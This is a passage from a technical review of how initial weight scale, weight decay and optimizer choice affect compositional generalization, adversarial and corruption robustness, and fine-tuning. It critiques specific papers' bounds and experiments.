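To explain this, Ali analysed a simplified model with two ways to fit the data. One uses a separate matrix for each pair of anchors and memorizes at a speed that doesn't depend on the initial scale. The other multiplies two shared matrices and at first learns at a rate proportional to γ², so halving the initial weights makes composing take four times as long. Weight decay helps if it erodes the memorized solution while the composing one is still growing. Ali argues that decay at the very start has no effect, because neither solution has formed yet.

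That last step doesn't fit the experiment well. The windows starting at steps 0 and 400 both include steps 400 to 5,000, so if decay in the first 400 steps did nothing, both windows should have worked, unless the few hundred steps after 5,000 were decisive. Ali's theorem about early decay also assumes that the decay stops before the network has memorized the data, which Ali estimates happens at 200–500 steps, but the decay in the failed run lasted for 5,000.

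A simpler explanation is that strong decay from the first step keeps the weights close to zero, which Ziyin and colleagues proved can happen in deep linear networks. The network would then learn the task only after the decay has stopped, when nothing discourages memorization. This would also explain why strong constant decay ruined accuracy in the grid.

Limiting decay to the middle of training also helped with SGD instead of the Adam-type optimizer used elsewhere. Accuracy was 0.99, compared with 0.52 under constant decay. But timing the decay didn't help on modular addition, where networks with constant decay grokked about five times sooner.

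### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Weight decay is the most likely reason. In Zhang's experiments, the optimizer multiplies the decay of 0.01 by a learning rate of at most about 0.0003. A weight with no loss gradient would then shrink by only about a tenth over all of training, so the initial scale could keep its influence.

Ali's decay was probably much stronger. The update rule printed in the paper also multiplies decay by the learning rate, but that would shrink such a weight by only 6% in 20,000 steps. So little shrinkage could hardly raise accuracy from 0.15 to 0.91. If the program left out the learning rate, the weight would shrink by 0.1% per step and lose nearly all its initial value within 5,000 steps. Decay this strong could simplify the network whatever its initial scale, so that starting smaller would only slow learning.

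This explanation doesn't account for why Ali's networks failed at every scale when there was no decay. Perhaps even half the standard scale was too large for them to compose without decay. Repeating the runs at a sixth of the standard scale would test this.

Training time is a less convincing explanation, though it is suggested by Ali's theory. Zhang's networks trained for about 92,000 steps and Ali's for 15,000–20,000, but Ali's learning rate was more than ten times as high. With Adam, how far a weight can move depends mainly on the learning rate times the number of steps, so by that measure Ali's networks could change more. Training the four failed seeds for longer would show whether they were just slow.

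Depth alone can't be the reason, because both studies include two-layer networks. Adding layers did make Ali's networks less reliable. At γ = 0.8, the four-layer networks had an accuracy of about 0.50 with decay in the middle of training and 0.15 with constant decay. But Zhang's ten-layer networks still composed when their initial weights were small. The difference in width, 64 versus 400, might also matter.

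The two tasks also differ in ways that could favour small weights in only one of them. In Zhang's task, the networks that compose work out the effects of both anchors in parallel and then combine them, which is possible because the operations are additions and subtractions. The other task uses random permutations, which have to be applied one after the other. Random permutations also have no numerical order for the embeddings to reflect, so a preference for orderly embeddings may not help.

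Another recent experiment showed no steady trend with scale. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes small transformers that learn one of two ways to sort a list, only one of which works on lists longer than those in training. Nearly all runs with very large initial weights learned the algorithm that fails on longer lists, compared with about half of the runs with very small weights. Some scales in between favoured one algorithm and some the other. The relative scale of the two layers also affected which algorithm the transformers learned.

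### Language and image tasks

SCAN is a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Zhang's version, "turn left" appeared only on its own during training but within longer commands during testing. Networks with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better than networks with large initial weights and weak weight decay, regardless of the amount of training data.

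The same was true on COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical descriptions of their meaning. With 20,000 training examples, both kinds of network exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar sentence structures but differed markedly on new ones. Because Zhang and colleagues changed initialization and decay together in these tests, the results don't show which caused the difference.

Ali used a version of SCAN in which "jump" was the command that appeared only on its own during training. No network produced a single fully correct sequence, with or without weight decay and regardless of the decay's timing. This doesn't contradict Zhang's result, because the "turn left" version is easier. In that version, commands such as "walk left" also teach the network the action of turning left. Ali also used much smaller networks, with embeddings of 32 numbers, and tried only one initialization scale.

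In the 2025 paper's one test with images, Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator on four of the eight combinations of two shapes, two colours and two sizes. With PyTorch's default initialization, the generator drew a triangle when asked for a small red circle, a combination missing from its training data. With smaller initial weights, it drew a circle. The test varied only the initialization, but it involved drawing simple shapes rather than recognizing objects in photographs.

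### Pretraining language models

Two studies have tested small initial weights in larger language models. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, trained models with 0.9 and 2.4 billion weights. Smaller initial weights combined with ten times the usual weight decay raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 4.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose from 21.8% to 40.2% and from 52.8% to 63.8%, in the same order.

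Weight decay may account for much of these gains. In smaller models with the same strong decay, the overall size of the weights ended up similar regardless of the initial scale. Training became less stable as models grew, so the 2.4-billion-weight model used γ = 0.58 in Zhang's notation, which is about half the standard scale for a layer with 2,048 inputs.

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, varied the initialization separately. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 makes the initial weights of a layer with 2,048 inputs 45 times smaller. The smaller weights lowered the loss on new text by 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion.

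They traced the shrinking benefit to the normalization and attention layers. Normalization layers divide a signal by its size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the initial weights are tiny, this constant is larger than the signal and distorts the result. Small initial weights also made the model attend too much to the first token. With a smaller constant and a modified attention layer, the benefit persisted as models grew. These changes made little difference at the standard initialization scale.

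Shrinking the initial weights lowered the loss only up to γ = 1, beyond which it rose again. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total that starts with the token's embedding. If the initial weights are smaller than at γ = 1, the layers' first contributions are too small compared with the embedding, and the network barely transforms its input early in training.

The evidence on memorization is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on computer code, small initial weights gave better predictions after about 2 billion tokens, but only after about 30 billion when they added Wikipedia articles, which contain many more facts to memorize. In the 1.5-billion-weight model with the modified architecture, however, Hang and colleagues found that small initial weights raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 8.8% to 13.0%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose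 by a similar amount, from 2.7% to 7.6%. Neither pretraining study held specific combinations out of the training data, so the gains may reflect better learning in general rather than a greater ability to combine familiar parts.

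## Do bounds on adversarial robustness explain the effect of initial weights?

Bounds on adversarial robustness mostly don't explain the effect of initial weights. In several experiments, networks with larger initial weights were easier to attack, but the bound proposed to explain this is too loose to predict the size of the effect or establish its cause. Other theory links vulnerability to lazy training, though rich training doesn't guarantee robustness.

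### How layer norms limit a network's response

A robustness bound limits how far a network's output can move when its input changes slightly. The simplest one follows the change from layer to layer. If two inputs differ by δ, a layer with weight matrix W turns the difference into Wδ, which is at most ‖W‖ times as long. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Biases cancel out, and ReLU never increases the difference between two values. For a network with L layers, this gives

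‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the same product is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. In wide layers of equal size with He initialization, each matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product over ten layers is about 33,000, yet a typical small change keeps roughly the same length from layer to layer. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason: the product doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1.

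*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared the product with the steepest slope found at real images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training.

Controlling such a product can still improve robustness. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (Liu, Cui and Chan, 2020) penalized a similar product during training. A fully connected network trained this way reached 90.1% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits, compared with 87.7% with ordinary weight decay. Limiting layer norms doesn't always work, though. A method that keeps weight matrices nearly orthogonal raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a weak attack from 27.7% to 34.6%, but lowered it under a stronger attack from 13.1% to 1.5%.

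### A bound that contains the initial weights

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues brought the initial weights into the product in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*. They mainly study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. In a graph convolutional network, each layer computes

H′ = φ(ÂHW),

where H holds the features of all the nodes, Â mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, W contains the weights and φ is the activation function.

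Suppose an attacker can change the node features by at most ε. After t steps of gradient descent, the output of a network with T layers changes by no more than

ε · S · ∏ᵢ (2^t ‖W₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W\*⁽ⁱ⁾‖).

The product runs over the layers, and S depends only on how the nodes are linked. W₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is layer i's initial weight matrix, and W\*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the local optimum that training moves it towards. The bound for other deep networks is the same except that it lacks S. If the attacker changes links instead of features, the bound also contains the square of the product, so it grows faster with the initial weights.

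The proof assumes that the gradient is never longer than a constant L times the distance to the optimum. A step with learning rate η then gives

‖W_(t+1)‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)‖W_t‖ + ηL‖W\*‖.

The learning rate η is at most 1/L, so 1 + ηL is at most 2, and repeating the step t times produces the powers of 2.

### What the experiments found

Ennadir and colleagues tested neural networks with two graph layers on Cora and CiteSeer, citation networks of 2,708 and 3,327 papers. They trained for 300 epochs and ran each experiment ten times. Most of the attacks added or removed links, up to 40% of the total. PGD chose the changes using the gradient of the classifier's loss, and Mettack used gradients that take the training process into account. They also tested an attack called DICE and random changes.

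Networks with larger initial weights lost more accuracy under attack, whether the weights came from a Gaussian, uniform or orthogonal distribution. For Gaussian weights, the gap between scales was 5 to 15 percentage points when the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the links.

The largest gap in the text is about 60 points, although the abstract gives a maximum of 50%. The larger gap comes from a different experiment, in which a fully connected network classified adversarially attacked MNIST digits after orthogonal, uniform, He or Glorot initialization. All four initializations gave similar accuracy on clean digits.

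These tests don't show whether the shape of the distribution matters, because Ennadir and colleagues scaled each distribution separately and their four MNIST schemes may not have had the same variance. In theory shape could matter, since a large square matrix of Gaussian or uniform weights has about twice the spectral norm of an orthogonal matrix with the same variance.

The Gaussian tests also provide little evidence about initial weights below the standard scale. For the DICE and random attacks, σ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. If σ is the standard deviation in every layer, even 0.1 is nearly three times the He scale for Cora's 1,433 input features. The He scale is 0.35 for a layer with 16 inputs, the size of the hidden layers, so 0.1 would be below the standard there. The sweep would then change the balance between layers as well as the overall scale.

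Many of the charts show only the drop from clean to attacked accuracy. That makes networks with different clean accuracy easier to compare, but a network that does badly on the clean graph has less accuracy to lose.

### Why the bound doesn't explain them

The factor 2^t is about 10³⁰ for each layer after 100 steps, and about 10⁹⁰ after the 300 epochs in the experiments. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a bound this large doesn't predict how much changing the initial weights should matter.

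Ennadir and colleagues note that (1 + ηL)^t can replace 2^t, and that this factor grows roughly linearly with t when the learning rate η is small. With their learning rate of 0.01 and 300 steps, the factor is about 20 if L = 1, but 3 × 10¹² if L = 10. The growth is nearly linear only while tηL is well below 1. Each step covers at most a fraction ηL of the distance to the optimum, so while tηL is that small, training has hardly moved the weights toward the optimum.

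The bound also gets worse as the weights converge. Once they have reached W\*, the ordinary norm product contains only the norms of W\*, with no powers of 2 and no separate term for the initial weights. For a convex loss, gradient descent with such small steps never moves the weights farther from W\*, so ‖W_t‖ cannot exceed ‖W₀‖ + 2‖W\*‖. Ennadir and colleagues prove that the term for the initial weights shrinks during training if the loss is strongly convex, but the loss of a network with hidden layers generally isn't strongly convex.

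The proof also has a gap. It applies the smoothness assumption to each layer separately, but a layer at its own optimum can still have a nonzero gradient if the other layers are not at theirs. The argument works if the norm covers the weights of all layers together, which gives a looser bound.

Even with a tight bound, we couldn't tell which initial scale gives a more robust network. Training from different initial weights can lead to different optima, so lowering ‖W₀‖ could raise or lower ‖W\*‖. For small fully connected networks, Khromov and Singh found that the steepest slope at the training examples grew 63-fold during training at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536, so its final value depended heavily on training.

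Lowering the upper bound doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten makes the bound ten times as large but doesn't change any prediction, with or without an attack. The bound is lowest when all the initial weights are zero, but Ennadir and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can't learn.

Other mechanisms could produce the same experimental results. In a citation network, an added link can bring in words that appear neither in the labelled papers nor in their close neighbours. Without weight decay, the weights for those words keep their initial values, so larger initial weights would add more noise. Larger initial weights may also have made training lazier. Measuring the trained networks' layer norms and their actual response to attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

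### Lazy training and adversarial attacks

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) links vulnerability to lazy training more directly. Its result covers two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs and m hidden units, where every input has length 1 and the first-layer weights start with a standard deviation of 1. If no unit's weight vector moves further than a constant times 1/√m during training, a step of order 1/√d along the gradient flips the prediction with high probability.

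The attack works because the network's output has size about 1, while its gradient with respect to the input has length at least √d/4. The random initial weights cause this steep slope, and lazy training changes them too little to remove it. Unlike the attacks of Melamed and colleagues, this one doesn't need off-data directions.

The theorem requires m to be at least d^2.4 but no more than a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, m can meet both conditions only when inputs have about 3 million dimensions or more. The experiments suggest that the result holds more widely. On MNIST zeros and ones, the perturbation needed to flip a prediction shrank roughly as 1/√d, even though every network had a test error below 1%.

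Wang and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples while limiting how far each weight vector could move. With all 784 pixels and a perturbation of length 0.2, accuracy under attack fell to zero when the limit was well below 25/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. When the limit was slightly above 25/√m, networks could become completely robust. With 1,000 hidden units, 25/√m is 0.79, or about 3% of a weight vector's initial length.

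Multiplying all of a trained network's first-layer weights by the same positive number doesn't change its predictions, so how far the weights move matters here only relative to their initial size. The same movement should have a larger effect when the initial weights are smaller. But these experiments varied how far the weights could move, not their initial scale.

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) splits a lazily trained network into its random initial function and a learned correction. The network squares each hidden unit's weighted sum and is trained on unlimited data from a quadratic function. Sensitivity here is the average squared length of the network's gradient with respect to its input. By Theorem 6.2, keeping the initial function leaves test error unchanged but adds that function's own sensitivity to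 the network's.

The two parts of this theorem can't both be true when there are at least as many hidden units as inputs. In that case, the test error is zero in the limit of large networks, so the trained network computes the true function and has the same gradients as that function. In the linearized network, the correction can also cancel the initial function exactly by changing every weight by minus half its initial value. Dohmatob and Bietti report simulations that match the theorem, but it is unclear how the simulations could match both parts.

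Their appendix has a more plausible result for networks in which only the output layer trains. The initial function raises both test error and sensitivity if regularization or early stopping leaves some of it in place, but raises neither if training reaches the optimum on unlimited data. This fits the earlier evidence that subtracting the untrained network's output improves accuracy on clean images.

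When Dohmatob and Bietti instead trained the first layer fully, the network's final sensitivity depended on the true function and the network's width, not on the initial weights. Training made the network more sensitive if the true function was steep compared with the network's initial function, and less sensitive otherwise.

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much a network's scores change when its input is changed slightly in a random direction, which is closer to random noise than to an attack. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST with either He initialization or a standard deviation of 1/m², where m is the number of hidden units. With 1,000 hidden units, 1/m² is 10⁻⁶, tens of thousands of times smaller than He's standard deviation for the first layer. The networks with tiny initial weights trained in the rich regime, and their scores changed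 much less. However, this measure rises and falls with the size of the scores, so a network that has barely learned anything would also do well on it.

### Rich training can also produce vulnerable networks

Leaving the lazy regime doesn't guarantee robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that on some datasets, gradient descent with very small steps tends to converge to two-layer ReLU networks that small perturbations can fool, even though robust networks fit the same data. This happens because gradient descent tends to maximize the margin relative to the size of the weights.

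*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for data that fall into clusters. The result holds from any initialization as long as training reaches a small loss, so smaller initial weights would not help in this setting. A single perturbation, or its reverse, can flip the predictions for many inputs.

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) predicts that, on data with K clusters, an ordinary ReLU network trained from small initial weights will be vulnerable to perturbations of order 1/√K. With a modified activation function, the same small initial weights should lead to a network that withstands perturbations whose size doesn't shrink as K grows. This is a conjecture supported by simulations, but it suggests that the benefit of small initial weights depends on the architecture.

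*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), a later paper on the lazy regime, cites recent findings that overfitting can make adversarial error grow without limit and that adversarial training reduces robustness if it goes on too long.

### Why attacks and common corruptions can give different answers

Mu and Gilmer noted that adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C but hurts on MNIST-C. Later results are also mixed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training could greatly lower accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and reduced contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that ordinary adversarial training could improve accuracy on corrupted images about as much as a more elaborate version.

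The strength of the training attacks may explain some of the disagreement. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), training against very small perturbations gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy fell for almost all corruptions as the training perturbations grew.

Corruptions change an image much more than typical attacks do. If the brightness corruption on MNIST-C raised every pixel by the average amount, 1.44 standard deviations, the image would move a Euclidean distance of about 40. A guarantee that covers only a small neighbourhood of the clean image doesn't apply that far away. The network's output could barely change near the clean image and still be wrong on the brightened one.

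A network can resist small attacks by ignoring faint patterns, but this may also hurt it on low-contrast images, such as foggy ones, where faint patterns may be all that is left of the object. Conversely, a network can be easy to attack and still handle random noise well.

For these reasons, the 60-point gap on attacked MNIST digits can't be used to estimate the gap on the corrupted images in MNIST-C. Testing the same trained networks on both datasets would show whether the same initial scale gives the most robustness to attacks and to corruption.

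## Does the effect survive standard training recipes?

A standard training recipe can remove the effect of initialization scale on ordinary test accuracy, but with a low learning rate and no weight decay, the effect can exceed 25 percentage points. These results don't show how initialization scale affects accuracy on corrupted images, because some weights can keep their initial values without affecting ordinary test accuracy.

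The main evidence comes from *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained 6,250 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of 25 initialization scales, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. They define "initialization memory" as how much a trained network's performance still depends on its initialization scale. They measure it by averaging test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, then subtracting the lowest average from the highest.

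### Large effects at a low learning rate

The networks had nine layers with batch normalization, and each initial weight had a standard deviation of σ/√n, where n is the number of inputs. The multiplier σ ranged from 0.1 to 2.5. PyTorch's default corresponds to a σ of 0.58, and He initialization to 1.41. Every run lasted 300 epochs (passes through the 40,000 training images) without data augmentation. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve. Das and colleagues tested the version of each network that had the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

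The table shows average test accuracy at batch size 128 for five of the scales.

| Optimizer | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.8 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 85.0% | 72.7% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Adam | 86.9% | 87.9% | 87.6% | 86.1% | 84.5% |

The SGD-trained networks reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, so those with large initial weights fitted the training data but generalized badly. Accuracy dropped by 10.7 points even between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.8, a range that includes both PyTorch's default and He initialization.

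Das and colleagues extended the SGD runs to 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. The spread hardly changed, though they tested only one seed.

At batch size 128, the spread across all 25 scales was 26.5 points for SGD, but 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay), and 4.0 for Muon, which makes the update to each weight matrix roughly orthogonal. Adding momentum to SGD, so that each step also includes past gradients, cut the spread from 22.8 to 10.9 points at batch size 16 but barely changed it at 128. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images cut SGD's spread at batch size 128 to 18.9 points.

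Deeper networks had trouble fitting even the training data. With SGD at batch size 128, a 56-layer ResNet's training accuracy fell from 81.9% at σ = 0.1 to 60.7% at σ = 2.5, and its test accuracy fell from 71.3% to 47.1%.

### No measurable effect with a standard recipe

Das and colleagues also trained the nine-layer network with a standard ResNet recipe, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and data augmentation. After 200 epochs at batch size 128, average test accuracy was 94.2% at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5. They tested no scales in between, but a large effect only at those scales seems unlikely.

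At batch size 16, the same recipe was unstable. Some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered. Das and colleagues suggest raising the learning rate gradually at the start, which would probably prevent this.

The training recipe mattered more than the initialization scale. Low-learning-rate SGD reached 85.0% at its best scale, about nine points below the standard recipe at either the smallest or the largest scale.

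The study's main limitation is that Das and colleagues tested the networks only on ordinary test images, not on CIFAR-10-C or any other shifted data.

### Batch normalization and the effective learning rate

Batch normalization explains much of the SGD result. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the unit's weighted sum over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Multiplying all the weights w entering the unit by c multiplies the sum, its mean and its standard deviation by c, so the normalized output stays the same. The loss L therefore satisfies

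L(cw) = L(w).

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

Weights that are c times as large therefore get gradients 1/c as large, so each SGD step changes them 1/c² as much relative to their size. The effective learning rate is proportional to η/‖w‖², where η is the ordinary learning rate. Raising σ from 0.1 to 2.5 makes the initial weights 25 times as large, which reduces the effective learning rate at the start of training by a factor of 625.

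The sweep over σ is largely a sweep over learning rates. If batch normalization followed every layer, multiplying the initial weights by c and the learning rate by c² would give the same network function at every step of SGD without weight decay. The output layer has no batch normalization after it, so the match is only approximate.

Das and colleagues report accuracies for SGD without weight decay at three learning rates, and the results fit this explanation well. The table sorts ten of these accuracies by η/σ².

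| Initial learning rate η | σ | η/σ² | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.00016 | 58.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 67.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.0016 | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.016 | 77.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 82.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 84.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 84.1% |

Accuracy rises almost steadily with η/σ², the learning rate divided by the square of the initialization scale, until the ratio becomes too large. Making the initial weights ten times smaller gave nearly the same accuracy as making the learning rate a hundred times larger (85.0% and 84.8%). Small initial weights probably helped here because the learning rate was too low for larger ones. Training for 5,000 epochs didn't fix this, so slow training wasn't the only problem. Larger steps relative to the weights also add more noise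 to training, which may be why generalization improved.

Weight decay removes the dependence on the starting size. In a layer followed by batch normalization, the gradient is always perpendicular to w, because moving along w doesn't change the output. A step of SGD therefore adds η²‖∇L‖² to the squared length of w, while decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². If G is the gradient's length when w has length 1, these two changes balance at

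‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ).

The effective learning rate is then √(2ηλ)/G, which doesn't contain the initial scale.

### Three time scales

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is a poor measure of how far training has erased the initial scale. They propose three sums over the training steps instead, where B is the batch size and the learning rate η can change from step to step:

- (1/B)·Ση² for the random noise in SGD;
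- λ·Ση for weight decay;
- Ση for optimizers such as Adam.

A network with two weights shows where these sums come from. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should learn to make the product equal 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². Let g = 2(ab − 1) be the rate at which the loss rises with ab. A gradient step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. The imbalance D = a² − b² then becomes

D_new = D(1 − η²g²).

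The terms proportional to η cancel. With infinitely small steps, D stays constant, as Saxe and colleagues found for linear networks, and the weights end up with

a² + b² = √(D² + 4).

If training starts from a = 1 and b = 6, D is −35 and a² + b² ends at about 35, although a = b = 1 fits equally well and gives a² + b² = 2.

Larger steps reduce the imbalance D more. In a simulation by Das and colleagues, D was still near −35 after 20 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, but about −3 with a rate of 0.04. If the training examples conflict, g remains nonzero for individual batches even after the average error reaches zero, so D keeps shrinking. The variance of this batch noise is proportional to 1/B, so the shrinkage it causes depends on the sum (1/B)·Ση².

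Weight decay multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. This multiplies the imbalance D by about 1 − 2ηλ, so D falls in proportion to e^(−2λΣη).

Adam scales the steps for a and b by separate factors p and q, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel, and D changes by about −2ηgab(p − q) per step. This can increase or reduce the imbalance. In the simulation, Adam without batch noise moved D only from −35 to about −27 before the gradient vanished. With batch noise, D reached about zero.

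In this model, D affects the size of the weights but not the trained network's prediction, since ab is 1 in every case. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation doesn't determine test accuracy or prove anything about ResNets with batch normalization.

Even so, the sums roughly predict their results. If we ignore the learning-rate schedule, SGD with a low learning rate and a batch size of 128 has a noise sum of 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 and lowering the batch size to 16 increases the sum to 4.7, and the spread with those settings was 9.7 points.

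The weight decay calculation can be checked against the runs that used SGD with an L2 penalty, though most of these used a single seed. The table covers batch size 128 and accounts for the cosine schedule, which roughly halves the average learning rate.

| Initial learning rate | L2 penalty λ | λ·Ση | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 23.8 points |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 18.5 points |
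| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 17.4 points |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.4 | 0.9 points |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 0.3 points |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 4.7 | 0.9 points |

Two quite different settings with a sum of about 0.5 gave nearly the same spread. The spread had almost vanished at 2.4. (Das and colleagues used the software library Keras, whose built-in L2 penalty is λ rather than λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. If they used that penalty, every sum in the table doubles.)

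### Leftover weights can outlast the effect on accuracy

Adam greatly reduces the effect of initial scale on ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't change a weight whose gradient is always zero. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, its update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,
w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε),

where g is now the gradient for the weight w, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade, and ε is a tiny constant. Both m and v start at zero. If g is zero at every step, they stay at zero and so does the change in w. The weight on an always-black pixel therefore keeps its initial value however long Adam runs.

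Adam can change the weights along other off-data directions. For example, if one pixel is always twice as bright as another in the training data, its weight has twice the gradient, but Adam takes steps of about the same size for both weights. This changes the combination of the two weights that has no effect on the training outputs, but doesn't necessarily make it smaller, and there is no way to tell from the training data whether the new value is better.

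Muon without weight decay does not change how a weight matrix acts on input directions orthogonal to all its training inputs. Its update is the accumulated gradient matrix multiplied from the left by other matrices, so any input direction that the gradient matrix maps to zero is also mapped to zero by the update. The small accuracy spreads for Adam and Muon are thus compatible with the weights left over from initialization not having changed.

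Weight decay shrinks the weights left over from initialization, but only to a fraction e^(−λΣη) of their original size, where λ is the weight decay coefficient and Ση is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. The table gives this fraction for the settings Das and colleagues used, again accounting for the cosine schedule.

| Setting | λ·Ση | Share of the initial value left |
|---|---|---|
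| Adam, no decay | 0 | 100% |
| AdamW, λ = 0.0001, batch size 128 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| AdamW, λ = 0.0001, batch size 16 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Standard recipe, decay applied directly to the weights | 1.6 | 21% |
| Standard recipe, L2 penalty with momentum | 16 (including momentum) | Almost 0% |

In this study, AdamW barely shrank the leftover weights, and the networks Das and colleagues tested had often trained for only part of the 300 epochs. Shrinking these weights to a tenth of their initial size would require a λ·Ση of 2.3, about 490 times its value at batch size 128.

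The standard recipe has two rows because Das and colleagues describe its regularization as weight decay in one place and as an L2 penalty in another. The two are equivalent for SGD without momentum. With a momentum of 0.9, the gradient of an L2 penalty accumulates over about ten steps, so the weights shrink about ten times as fast as they do when decay is applied to them directly. About a fifth of each leftover weight remained if they used weight decay, and almost nothing if they used an L2 penalty.

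The difference between a penalty and direct decay is even larger with Adam. With an L2 penalty, the only gradient on a leftover weight is λw. Adam divides this gradient by its typical size, so the first steps are about η for any λ, unless λw is as small as ε. With η = 0.001, a leftover weight of 0.05 would lose most of its value within a few hundred steps. AdamW applies decay directly and would leave the same weight almost unchanged in the runs above.

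Batch normalization doesn't remove leftover weights either. On test images, it uses averages saved from training, so it doesn't adapt to the extra variation that a corruption adds. The effect of the leftover weights on a unit's response to a corrupted image depends on their size relative to the trained ones. Multiplying all of the unit's weights by ten would leave the response unchanged, but enlarging only the leftover ones would change it.

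The practical effect may be small in the networks Das and colleagues trained, because a convolutional filter has few off-data directions and CIFAR-10 photographs have no border that is black in every image. The calculation matters more for fully connected networks on data such as MNIST, where the images do share a black border. One could test this directly by training fully connected networks on MNIST with Adam, Adam with an L2 penalty, and AdamW, each from several initialization scales, and comparing their accuracy on MNIST-C.

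### A random output layer on a pretrained network

Engineers often start from a pretrained network and replace its output layer, so only that layer starts with random weights. They can then train every layer (full fine-tuning) or freeze the pretrained layers and train only the new one (linear probing).

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods on ten shifted test sets, including sketches, satellite images from other continents and new kinds of animal within familiar categories. It also tested linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, which trains the output layer before the other layers change.

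| Method | Ordinary test accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original data closely. Stopping fine-tuning when it performed best on shifted data raised its average only to 61.3%.

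The explanation also involves directions along which training leaves the weights unchanged. When a network trains from scratch, these weights stay random, so small values are safest. After pretraining, these weights can be useful, but fine-tuning changes the output layer so that it no longer fits them.

For example, suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced a single feature, 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂. An output weight of 1.41 then gives the correct answer. Even if every fine-tuning example has x₂ = 0, linear probing still finds this weight, because only 1.41 fits the examples.

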